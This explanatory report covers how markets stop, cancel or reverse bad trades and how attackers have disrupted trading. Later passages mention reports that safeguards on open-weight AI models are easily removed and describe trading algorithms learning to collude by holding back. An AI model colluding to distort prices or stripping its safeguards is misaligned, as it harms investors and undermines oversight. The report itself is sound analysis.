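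The exchanges expect the bands to have little effect on a normal night. Using data from Blue Ocean, the largest overnight venue, they estimated that the bands would affect about one security a day and less than 0.1% of volume. But the data come from a period when there was little overnight trading, and safeguards matter most on unusual nights. The exchanges plan to replace the system in late 2027 with bands that move during the night and may be narrower.

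There are also no price bands between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., or between 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., when many companies publish their results. These periods make up nine and a half of the 23 trading hours. The exchanges left the bands out of the morning hours so that prices could adjust to news. Exchanges still have other protections outside the regular session. Nasdaq, for example, applies its own limits on order prices overnight and can cancel clearly mistaken trades, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

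## Cancelling trades, settling them and closing a market

Order limits and trading halts prevent new trades but don't undo completed ones. People can sometimes cancel completed trades, because a trade at an exchange is only a promise until it settles, usually a day later. If that isn't enough, they can close the whole market.

### Clearly erroneous trades

In the United States, officials can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, which FINRA's *11891. General* defines as one with an obvious error in any of its terms, such as the price or the number of shares. FINRA is the brokers' self-regulatory body, and its rules cover trades made outside the exchanges. The exchanges have very similar rules.

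At an exchange, a broker that took part in the trade can ask for a review, normally within 30 minutes, and officials can also start one themselves. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade, or in extraordinary circumstances by the start of trading the next day. The officer compares the trade's price with a reference price, usually the last sale before it. The table shows how far apart the two prices must be for the trade to count as clearly erroneous.

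| Type of event | Regular hours, for stocks without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| One stock, priced at $25 or less | 10% | 20% |
| One stock, priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One stock, priced above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Most trades during regular hours are no longer open to review, because the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands should already have blocked any extreme price. Officials can still intervene if the bands were unavailable, if a broker's technical fault let a trade through outside them, or if a trade took place during a halt.

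The rule matters more at night. Suppose the pension fund's stock closes at $50, so its lower overnight band is $40, and the last sale was also at $50. A sale at $44 is within the band but 12% below the last sale, so an officer could cancel it. If the price instead slid to $44 in many small steps, each trade would be close in price to the one before and would normally stand.

The threshold for cancelling trades is highest for the largest events, because they may involve so many trades that market participants need to know quickly which ones will stand. One bad trade is therefore easier to cancel than the trades caused by a fault that affects hundreds of stocks. After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

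After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from the reference price, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Investors had traded about two billion shares, worth $56 billion, in the worst 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and nearly all of those trades stood.

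The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the crash, and any such threshold produces some odd results. If a share was worth $40 beforehand, someone who bought it at $16 had the trade cancelled, while someone who paid $17 kept the share. A trader who had hedged could end up worse off than one who had done nothing. For example, a trader who bought 1,000 shares at $15 and quickly sold them at $30 would have made $15,000. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the trader has to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 to deliver them and loses about $10,000.

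During the crash, traders had worried about which trades would be cancelled. In June 2010, according to the Federal Register, FINRA proposed a specific rule for events involving 20 or more securities. With a fixed 30% threshold, a trader can at least estimate during a crash which trades will stand.

### The nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went much further in March 2022. It cancelled $12 billion of nickel trades, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*, although the buyers and sellers had made them deliberately.

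Several companies had sold nickel futures short, so they would lose money if the price rose. One was Tsingshan, a Chinese metals manufacturer. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) puts its short position at between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes. Only about a fifth of this position was on the exchange, so the LME didn't know its full size.

When the price rises, the clearing house demands that short sellers post more margin, which is collateral to cover its losses if they default. Those who can't pay have to buy nickel to close their positions. Their buying pushes the price up further and leads to more margin calls, much like the feedback in a flash crash, except that the price rises.

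Traders began to worry about supplies of Russian nickel after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes what followed. On 7 March the price rose by about two thirds to close at $48,078 a tonne, a move nearly five times as large as any other in the previous 20 years. The clearing house, LME Clear, called for about $7 billion of margin during the day, and three members missed the first deadline.

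The nickel price kept climbing early on 8 March. The exchange's price bands rejected a trade only until the traders confirmed they meant it. At about 4:49 a.m., with the price at around $60,000, the staff on duty suspended the bands because the trades were clearly genuine. The staff were relatively junior, the LME had not trained them to recognise every cause of a disorderly market, and they didn't alert senior managers, according to City AM's *FCA fines London Metal Exchange £9.2m over 2022 nickel volatility*.

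The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 and had concluded by 5:50 that the market was disorderly. The price peaked at $101,365 at 6:08. Chamberlain consulted colleagues, and the exchange suspended nickel trading at 8:15.

By then LME Clear had calculated that, at the latest prices, its members would owe another $19.75 billion that morning. The exchange's own estimates implied that 12 of the 45 members would default and that the losses would exceed the clearing house's default fund by about $400 million, according to Heilbron (2025), in *Lessons From Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022*. At 9:00 about 25 executives met for 52 minutes and discussed four options:

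- They could let the trades stand and demand the full margin, which risked the defaults. LME Clear would then have to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions and push the price up again.
- They could let the trades stand but base margin on the previous day's closing price. Members would owe only $570 million more, but LME Clear would hold too little collateral against trades at up to $100,000 a tonne.
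- They could adjust the prices, which would bind traders to deals they had never agreed to.
- They could cancel the trades.

Chamberlain chose to cancel the trades. Nobody could identify when trading had become disorderly, so the cancellation covered trades from midnight onward. The LME announced it at 12:05 p.m., less than four hours after suspending trading. The nickel market stayed closed until 16 March, while Tsingshan's banks arranged support for the company.

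### The lawsuits and the objection to cancelling

Elliott, a hedge fund group that had sold nickel that morning, sued for $456 million in lost profits. The trading firm Jane Street sued for about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. Both lost in the High Court in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025. Three other groups then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*.

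Elliott argued that an exchange could cancel trades only when its own systems had malfunctioned. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The limits Elliott relied on came from rules on algorithmic trading, and Elliott had made its trades in another part of the market. The law separately requires an exchange to be able to cancel any trade in exceptional cases.

Elliott also complained that the LME had not given it a hearing or investigated the cause of the price rise. The judges accepted that a fair process normally includes a hearing, but held that there had been no time for a meaningful one. Chamberlain did not know that the exchange's own staff had suspended the price bands, but the judges held that he could decide the market was disorderly without knowing why prices had risen.

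Jane Street's trades had already cleared and Elliott's had not, but this made no difference. Both firms had traded under rules that let the exchange cancel trades, so they had a right to be paid only if it didn't. The clearing house's guarantee protects a trader against the other side's default, but not against cancellation.

The main objection to cancelling the trades is that it moved losses from some traders to others. Heilbron estimates that it wiped out $1.3 billion of profit and loss between the parties. The short sellers avoided large payments, and firms that had sold at high prices lost their gains. Jane Street said traders needed confidence that exchanges would respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

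The cancellation may also have damaged trust in the clearing house. Large US banks lowered their credit ratings for LME Clear, and traders traded less nickel on the LME after the market reopened. A clearing house normally puts some of its own money at risk if members default. Heilbron is concerned that it has less reason to watch for dangerous positions if an exchange can prevent defaults by cancelling trades.

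The argument about incentives is strong, but letting the trades stand would also have shifted losses onto members that had done nothing wrong, who would have paid through the default fund. Forced buying might then have caused more defaults. Members did, however, know the default fund's rules in advance, whereas nobody could have known which trades Chamberlain would cancel.

The LME could have avoided the choice by stopping the price rise earlier. The FCA fined it £9.2 million for weak controls, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange agreed to settle early. The LME has since limited daily price moves to 15%, according to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025). With that limit, nickel could not have risen above about $55,300 on 8 March.

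### What settlement changes

Before settlement, cancelling a trade mostly means changing records. If a broker owes the clearing house 100,000 shares after netting, and the exchange cancels the broker's sales of 30,000 shares, the broker then owes 70,000 and the brokers on the other side are due 30,000 fewer. Nobody has to return shares or money. The central depository hasn't yet changed its ownership records, so the shares still belong to the sellers.

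Netting also means nobody has to trace particular shares. A market maker may have resold the pension fund's shares within seconds, and the next buyer may have resold them again, but the clearing house needs only each broker's new total. Each firm in the chain still has a new position to deal with, as in the hedging example from 2010.

After settlement, the buyer owns the shares and the seller has the money. Many countries' laws make this transfer final, even if one side goes bankrupt soon afterwards, so people can safely spend, lend or resell what they have received. The European Union has had a law on settlement finality since 1998.

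Finality makes a trade much harder to undo, but some remedies remain. The two sides can agree to a new trade in the opposite direction, or a court can order compensation or seize the proceeds of fraud. These remedies can require finding the recipient, who may refuse to cooperate or have nothing left to return.

Investors sometimes trade for several days based on seriously wrong information about a new or changed security. FINRA's rules allow an officer to cancel the whole series of trades, except those that have reached their settlement date.

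### Closing the whole market

A closure prevents new trades for days or months. The New York Stock Exchange closed on 31 July 1914, as war spread in Europe. Its members feared that Europeans would sell their American shares and take the money home in gold. During the closure, some people traded shares in the street nearby. The exchange resumed share trading on 12 December, at first only above minimum prices.

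US stock markets also closed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which damaged telephone lines and offices in lower Manhattan and left many firms unable to trade. Exchanges and brokers tested their systems over the weekend, and the markets reopened on 17 September. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 7.1% that day.

That week the SEC used its emergency powers for the first time, temporarily relaxing its rules so that companies could more easily buy back their own shares. It can also suspend all trading in US shares for up to 90 days unless the President objects. In most situations the exchanges would probably close first, since they can do so under their own rules.

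Closing a market causes financial strain because people still have to meet their other obligations. A pension fund must pay pensions, and a broker must repay loans that it had planned to cover by selling shares. On 12 September 2001 the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion through its emergency lending facility, compared with around $200 million on a typical day. Investors also lose the prices they use to value funds and collateral, and they can't adjust their hedges. When the LME suspended nickel trading, it also had to postpone deliveries of the metal.

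A long closure also encourages trading elsewhere, with fewer protections. It gives people time to repair systems, arrange loans and decide what to do about earlier trades, but it doesn't remove anyone's reason to sell. The closures of 1914 and 2001 were responses to war and physical damage, so they are weak evidence about how well a closure would work against faulty programs. A closure would at least stop those programs from trading.

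### Crypto markets on 10 October 2025

Crypto markets trade continuously and have no market-wide closure. On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly after the US stock market had closed for the weekend, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell within hours from above $120,000 to around $105,000, and many smaller tokens fell much further.

Much of the selling was automatic. A trader with $1,000 of collateral can often hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin futures, so a 10% fall wipes out the collateral. The exchange's program tries to close the position before that happens. It does this by selling, which can push the price down further and force more sales, just as stop orders can. Over 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions belonging to about 1.6 million traders, according to CoinGlass, a data company. That figure is the size of the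 positions, not the amount traders lost. If every trader had put up 10% collateral, as in the example above, the collateral would have totalled about $1.9 billion.

Some exchanges also closed profitable positions, which they do when the losing side's collateral and the exchange's insurance fund can't cover what the winners are owed. As in the nickel case, traders on the winning side give up part of what they expected to gain. But here a program applied a rule the exchange had set in advance, and did so within seconds, while executives in London had time to decide whether to make the margin call.

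Crypto exchanges can pause their own trading, but no one had the power to pause them all at once. A pause at one exchange would have left its customers unable to trade while prices moved elsewhere, a problem similar to the one in sterling in 2016. Share traders had the weekend to think, and US share prices rose on the Monday, but Trump had softened the threat by then, so the delay may not have caused the rise.

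Some of the trades could technically have been reversed, because most large crypto exchanges record trades in their own databases and can correct them until customers withdraw the money. On Binance, the largest exchange, a few tokens had fallen far below their prices elsewhere, which set off some of the forced sales. Binance let the trades stand and paid the affected customers about $283 million. Compensation lets traders on the other side keep their profits, but it requires a company that is able and willing to pay.

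### Faster settlement

The EU, the UK and Switzerland plan to move from two-day to one-day settlement in October 2027, as the United States already has. Under one-day settlement, a trade made on Monday afternoon settles on Tuesday. FINRA's latest deadline for cancelling an ordinary error is the start of trading on Tuesday, only hours before the trade settles. Under two-day settlement, the deadline fell more than a day before.

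The change makes little difference for an error that someone notices at once. Even the LME's cancellation came about 11 hours after the day's first nickel trades. The lost day matters more for a fault that goes unnoticed, such as a program that slowly builds up the wrong position at normal prices.

Tokenised securities could shorten the process further. These are shares or bonds recorded as digital tokens, often on a ledger that many firms share. In *Modernising money and markets* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability argues that tokenisation can make the financial system more stable if firms adopt it responsibly. The Bank and the FCA made further commitments to support it in May 2026.

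Tokens make instant settlement easier. A program can exchange the share and the money in a single step, so that either both change hands or neither does. Neither side then has to worry that the other will go bankrupt overnight. But the exchange also has no time to cancel the trade before ownership changes. An official who spots a wrong price ten minutes later has to recover shares that now belong to someone else.

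Instant settlement also gives up most of the benefit of netting. Suppose the pension fund's stock trades at $50, and the broker buys 900,000 shares and sells one million in a day. With netting, the broker settles by delivering 100,000 shares worth $5 million. If each trade settled separately, it would deliver one million shares worth $50 million and pay $45 million for the 900,000 it bought. It could reuse shares and money during the day, but it would need enough of both to settle each trade as it happened. Markets may therefore choose to settle tokenised securities in batches, which would preserve some time for cancellations.

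Instant settlement doesn't apply to futures in the same way, because they are agreements to trade at a later date. Tsingshan's short position would have needed margin for months, however quickly the exchange processed each trade.

Tokenisation doesn't have to make trades irreversible. A ledger's designers can give an issuer or depository the power to freeze tokens or move them back. They then have to decide who holds that power and how to protect it, since anyone who stole it could move other people's property.

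Without such a power, reversing a transaction depends on agreement among the ledger's users. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a program on the Ethereum network. The fund's code held the ether in a separate account for about four weeks before the attacker could withdraw it. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software that moved the money back, and most of the network adopted it in July. A minority refused on principle and continued running the old version, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

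## Deliberate attacks on automated markets

Most of the failures described so far began with a mistake, but the attacker who took The DAO's ether did so on purpose. Unlike a faulty program, an attacker may look for the limit that would stop them, hide what they have done, and start again from another account after someone stops them. Sarao's spoofing was also deliberate, but he didn't interfere with anyone's controls. Other attackers have targeted the news that traders rely on, a bank's trading terminal, the models that choose trades, and the systems that keep a market running.

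### False news: the Associated Press hoax

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) news agency's Twitter account to falsely report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion of its value in about three minutes, and the Dow fell 0.98%, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. Both soon recovered.

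The fall was far too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, which requires a 7% drop. It was also too small for officials to cancel most of the trades as clearly erroneous. People ended it by correcting the information. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes and that the White House said the president was fine. Prices fell for only about three minutes, so some traders may have doubted the tweet before they saw an official denial.

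Most of the $136.5 billion was a paper loss that lasted a few minutes. Investors who sold near the bottom lost real money. If the pension fund's program had sold 5,000 shares during the dip at $49.50 instead of $50, the hoax would have cost the fund $2,500, and the trades would have stood.

It isn't clear how much of the selling came from programs. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people probably sold first. High-frequency firms didn't react until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most of their programs respond to data within milliseconds. Hunsader thought that programs then joined in, and that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, faster than in 2010. However, a program that waited for other accounts to repeat the news could also have taken 15 seconds. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and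 the Hack Crash* cautions that the speed of the event and the secrecy of trading algorithms make it hard to establish what caused what.

A week later the head of the CFTC said the hoax had made the agency's work on rules for automated trading more urgent, according to Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013). But limits on orders would have done little about the cause, which was a false message sent from a real account. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's government, over a series of attacks that included the tweet.

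### A trading terminal: Energobank

In February 2015, the rouble's exchange rate with the dollar swung wildly for 14 minutes. Hackers had used malicious software to trade in the name of Energobank, a regional Russian bank, according to Group-IB, a security company the bank hired to investigate.

Accounts of the attack's size differ. Insurance Journal (2016), which carried Bloomberg's story, reports more than $500 million of orders, and Fortune (2016) says the rate moved between 55 and 66 roubles per dollar. Group-IB's *Analysis of Attacks Against Trading and Bank Card Systems* reports more than $400 million of trades and a range of 55 to 62. The dollar totals may differ partly because not every order became a completed trade. Group-IB estimated the losses in the millions, while WeLiveSecurity (2016), the news site of another security company that helped with the investigation, calls Energobank's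 own losses marginal.

No published account identifies a safeguard that stopped the orders. The rate settled back once they ended, as it would after a flash crash. Fortune reports that the Moscow Exchange would confirm only that hackers hadn't broken into its own systems, and that Russia's central bank found no evidence of manipulation and attributed the swing to mistaken trades. The orders came from a member authorized to trade, so a hijacked terminal and a careless trader could look much the same to the exchange.

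A limit on the total value of orders would have worked in either case. At a steady rate, $500 million of orders in 14 minutes is about $36 million a minute, so a $50 million cap would have blocked further orders after about 84 seconds. The cap would have to be on a computer that the hackers hadn't reached, which is another reason for the US and European rules that put a client's limits under the broker's control.

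The hackers don't appear to have made a profit, and Group-IB suggested that they may have been rehearsing for another attack. Investigators of market manipulation often start by looking at who gained from a price move, which does little to help them find someone who only wants to cause disruption or test a weapon.

### The model: Two Sigma

Someone with access to a trading model can change what a firm buys without sending an order. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, uses computer models to forecast prices. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged Jian Wu, who had designed some of those models, with fraud. Wu was a fugitive at the time, and the charges remain allegations.

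The US Department of Justice's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* alleges that Wu obtained approval for models between 2021 and 2023 and then secretly changed their parameters, the numbers that control a model's behavior. According to the SEC, which filed its own lawsuit, the changes made the models largely copy the forecasts of existing Two Sigma models, while Wu presented them as original. Authorities say Two Sigma paid Wu $23.5 million in 2022. The SEC says the altered trading cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

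Copied forecasts are dangerous because a fund relies on its models making different mistakes. Suppose a fund runs ten unrelated strategies, each of which typically gains or loses $1 million a day. Their gains and losses partly cancel out, so the whole fund typically gains or loses about $3.2 million (√10). If four of the strategies secretly copy a fifth, those five act like one strategy that typically gains or loses $5 million, and the whole fund's typical daily change rises to about $5.5 million (√(5² + 5)). The fund has taken on over 70% more risk, even if every order has a normal price and size.

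Order limits are therefore a poor defence against this kind of tampering. According to Stempel, a Reuters reporter, employees instead noticed in 2023 that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than expected. This check was based on the models' output and didn't depend on their settings still being the approved ones. Authorities say Wu then made further unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. The firm fired Wu in 2024.

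In January 2025 the SEC alleged that Two Sigma had waited four years to fix weaknesses its employees had noticed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). The firm's approval process offered little protection if a model's designer could change the model after approval without anyone else's consent. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations, which also included breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers.

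### The infrastructure: an exchange, a supplier and a bank

Attackers can also stop a market without placing an order or changing a model. In August 2020, attackers flooded the website of New Zealand's stock exchange, NZX, with traffic, and trading stopped on four days, according to RNZ's *FMA slams NZX over cyber attacks, says it was slow to react* (2021).

Companies' announcements appeared on the website, so while it was down, some investors might have traded on news that others couldn't see. NZX halted the market to keep it fair. A halt normally limits the damage from a fault, but in this case most of the damage came from the halt itself. NZX later arranged another way to publish announcements, which allowed trading to continue during further attacks.

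New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority had already begun to review NZX's technology after heavy trading caused outages in April 2020, the NZ Herald reports. The review found that NZX lacked the technology and trained staff to meet its legal obligations, and NZX accepted this finding (NZX, 2021). By June 2022 the regulator was satisfied that the exchange had carried out its improvement plan, according to a summary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, *Release of NZX obligations annual review* (2022).

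ION sells software that brokers use to process futures trades after making them. On 31 January 2023 a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable systems and demand payment to restore them, forced ION to shut some of its services. The attack affected 42 clients, and Insurance Journal (2023) attributes it to LockBit, a Russian criminal group. About a fifth of CME's clearing members were among those affected, according to *One-fifth of CME clearing members hit by Ion hack*.

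Futures markets stayed open, but some brokers had to process trades by hand and struggled to keep their records up to date. This was a serious problem because clearing houses demand margin every day, and a broker needs to know which clients owe it. Lukken (2023), in *FIA's CEO Walt Lukken speaks on cyber resilience before CFTC*, says that the Futures Industry Association, which he heads, held a call with about 150 people on the first morning, and that more than 700 were invited by the end of the week. He adds that exchanges and clearing houses extended their deadlines and kept their systems open longer so that brokers could catch up.

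ION rebuilt its systems over the weekend, and clients began to reconnect on 6 February. The CFTC warned that some brokers couldn't send it accurate data on time, which gave regulators a poorer view of the market while it was under strain. More than a month later, the agency was still catching up on its weekly report of traders' positions.

In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the New York broker owned by ICBC, China's largest bank, cut it off from the systems it used to settle clients' trades in US government bonds. Bloomberg reported that the broker sent settlement details to other firms on a USB stick carried by a messenger. Reuters reported that unsettled trades left the broker temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, a US bank that handles settlement, and that its Chinese parent provided money to cover the debt. Some clients sent their trades through other brokers in the meantime.

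Using a messenger was a sensible improvisation, but it was far from running a market by hand. A USB stick can carry the details of thousands of trades, but the recipient needs a working computer to read them. If the same attack had disabled BNY Mellon, delivering the stick would not have helped.

### How AI has changed the threat

None of these attacks is known to have involved AI. AI systems have since become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which could make such attacks cheaper and more common. In *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) described this as the most immediate risk AI poses to financial stability, and said authorities should now consider it more likely that an attack will disrupt many firms at once.

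The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the following month, reports that by late May Anthropic had used one of its models to find 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, the freely shared code on which many companies depend. It also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed 423 bugs in a month, about 20 times its usual number. Finding these flaws before attackers do helps defenders, but they still have to repair them.

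Suppose a clearing house can safely test and install 50 repairs a month, and its suppliers issue 60. After a year it will have 120 known weaknesses still unrepaired, and an attacker may need only one. The clearing house could install repairs faster by testing them less, but a faulty repair can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world.

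The Bank considers three scenarios. In the best one, defenders keep up and the list of unrepaired weaknesses stays about the same length. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves well, but attackers reach several of them through a shared supplier, much as happened with ION. In the worst one, the list grows quickly and attackers exploit the same weakness at many firms, which could interrupt trading, clearing and settlement at the same time.

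Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, also show rapid progress. According to the Bank of England, by mid-2026 recent models had completed simulated attacks on two small company networks, which no earlier model had done. In another test, a model took just over ten minutes to work out how unfamiliar software functioned, a task that took a human expert about 12 hours.

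The simulated attacks were easier than real ones because nobody was defending the networks. A bank's security team might notice an intruder and cut the connection, so the results don't show how often these models would succeed against a large exchange. The most advanced models can also be expensive to use at scale, which may hold back criminals with little money. But the Bank notes that the cost of running models has fallen considerably and could fall further.

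Developers' restrictions may not keep such abilities from criminals for long. The Bank cites evidence that people can often easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The evidence also suggests that these models may trail the best closed models by only four to eight months. If that lag holds, criminals could have tools comparable to the models in these tests by early 2027.

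### Plans for recovery

Firms can't expect to stop every attack, so the Bank is also asking how they would recover. One option is to rebuild a system from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything from trusted copies onto empty machines, in a separate environment that the attacker can't reach. Another is for key firms to keep a completely separate system ready to take over. Breeden also asked whether one institution should be able to provide another's basic services during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. These were questions for regulators and firms to consider, and neither Breeden nor the Bank's report made them requirements.

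A bare-metal rebuild restores the software, but a broker also needs accurate records of what it owns and owes. If an attacker began altering those records on Monday and staff noticed on Thursday, Wednesday's backup would contain false entries. They would have to restore Sunday's copy and add three days of trades from the records of exchanges, custodians and the clearing house. By then, those trades would normally have settled, so officials could no longer simply cancel the mistaken ones.

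A stand-in firm needs enough spare capacity and must not share the weakness that disabled the first firm. Two banks with separate computers, for example, may still run the same supplier's software. Better defences can also create new dependence. The Bank warns that if firms rely on a handful of AI companies to find and repair their weaknesses, a failure at one of those companies could affect many firms.

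### Which safeguards depend on the attacker

Every automatic safeguard depends on the attacker not controlling the computer that runs it or the data it uses. The table lists what an attacker would need to defeat each one, and what people might fall back on.

| Safeguard | What an attacker would need to control | What people could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits | The broker's computer that applies them | The exchange's limits and kill switch |
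| Monitoring by staff | The alerts, or the records behind them | Other firms' records of the same trades |
| A firm's kill switch | The switch, or staff's access to it | The exchange's kill switch |
| Price bands and circuit breakers | The price data or the exchange's computers | A halt that staff order themselves |
| Cancelling trades | The exchange's record of trades | Copies at brokers and the clearing house |

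Closing a market is the hardest safeguard for an attacker to block, because staff can disconnect the machines. But reopening it requires systems and records that people trust, and NZX's attackers either wanted the market closed or didn't mind. An attacker can also make a safeguard irrelevant without disabling it, as the AP hoax did by changing what traders believed.

Most of the fallbacks in the table belong to organisations other than the one under attack, and the real recoveries depended on outside organisations too. Exchanges and clearing houses gave ION's clients more time, and ICBC's broker could draw on its parent's money and its counterparties' working computers.

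None of these attackers controlled many firms' systems at once. The AP hackers had one Twitter account, the Energobank hackers had one bank's access to the market, and Wu allegedly altered models at one firm. The attack on ION affected the most firms, but it disabled a service they shared, and there is no sign that the attackers could trade through those firms or switch off their limits. Financial markets have not had to recover from an attack that took over most of their large firms at once, so the speed of these recoveries is a poor guide to how long such a recovery would take.

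## How trading algorithms come to act together without an agreement

Someone had to plan each of the attacks described so far, but trading programs can also act together when nobody has planned it and their owners have never been in contact. They may sell at the same moment because they hold the same shares, or learn from experience that they earn more when they don't compete too hard. If they can plan ahead, they may also learn to push a price up together and then sell to investors who buy whatever has been rising.

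### Crowding: the losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large amounts of money. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo didn't have the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they calculated what a simple strategy of the same general type would have earned. The strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better.

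The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, or 6.85% in total. On Friday it gained 5.92%. A fund that borrowed to run the strategy at four times the size would have lost about 27% in three days, and would have missed the recovery if it had then closed its positions.

Khandani and Lo attribute the losses to one or more large funds having to sell quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) point out in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that the funds managed their money independently and had no formal connection. The losses spread only through market prices.

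Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own money, owns $100 million of shares and has sold short another $100 million. A second fund with the same positions starts to close them, which pushes the shares they own down 2% and the shares they have shorted up 2%. The first fund loses $4 million, or 16% of its capital. To bring each position back to four times its remaining capital of $21 million, it has to sell $14 million of the shares it owns and buy back $18 million of those it shorted. Those trades cause similar losses at the next fund with the same positions. The same feedback occurs in a flash crash, but here it can continue for days.

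A market-wide circuit breaker gives little protection against this, because some shares rise while others fall. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of the three bad days. The quick rebound on Friday supports the idea of forced selling, since bad news about the companies would probably have had a more lasting effect. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from a reconstructed strategy, not the funds' accounts.

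### Crowding through shared models

The funds suffered in 2007 because their holdings overlapped. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, argue that AI adds another source of crowding. Firms that train similar models on the same data may make the same forecasting mistakes, even if they hold different shares today.

In their model, each AI system's forecast error has a part that all the systems share and a part of its own:

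error = r × shared part + √(1 − r²) × own part.

If both parts have a typical size of 1, the average error of 100 systems has a typical size of √(r² + (1 − r²)/100). When r is 0, the systems' mistakes mostly cancel out and the average error is 0.1. When r is 0.6, the value Meng and Chen use, the average error is about 0.61, roughly six times as large, even though each system is as accurate as before. Meng and Chen tested their theory on simulations matched to real data, so their results show how such crowding could work but not how much of it exists.

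Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep* (Hall, 2024). He imagined a program called "Val" that trades on its estimate of what assets are worth. Investors move their money to whatever performs best, so programs like Val would push out human traders. Once firms came to see the same design as best, nobody would have a financial reason to pay for a different one. The market would lose the variety in what traders know and the mistakes they make, which is part of what makes it resilient.

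Hall compared this with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel laureates. Other firms hired mathematicians to make the same kinds of trades, and the fund almost collapsed in 1998. Hall acknowledged that new AI models might make markets more diverse at first, and called his longer-term prediction an intuition.

### A market with two informed traders

Crowded programs act alike because they have similar positions or forecasts. In learned collusion, each program's behaviour depends on how the others have been trading. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied this in a simulated market with four kinds of participant:

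- Informed traders, two in the main experiments, know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period.
- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- A third group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price drops below the asset's usual value.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and random orders, but not who sent them, and sets the price.

A new asset replaces the old one each period, much as traders might move from one expiring option to the next.

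An informed trader who knows that the asset is worth more than its price wants to buy, but each purchase raises the price for both informed traders. Suppose the asset usually sells for $100 and will be worth $112, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the two traders buy. The table leaves out the random orders.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
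| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The traders earn most together when both hold back, as a cartel would. But either can then earn another $2,250 by buying more. If they meet only once, each should expect the other to compete. Holding back also makes the price less accurate, leaving it $6 below the asset's true value instead of $4.

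### How the programs learn

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order it could place in every situation. A situation consists of the last period's price and the true values of the last asset and the current one. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, each table holds 46,500 estimates.

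After each trade, the program updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + g × best estimate for the next situation).

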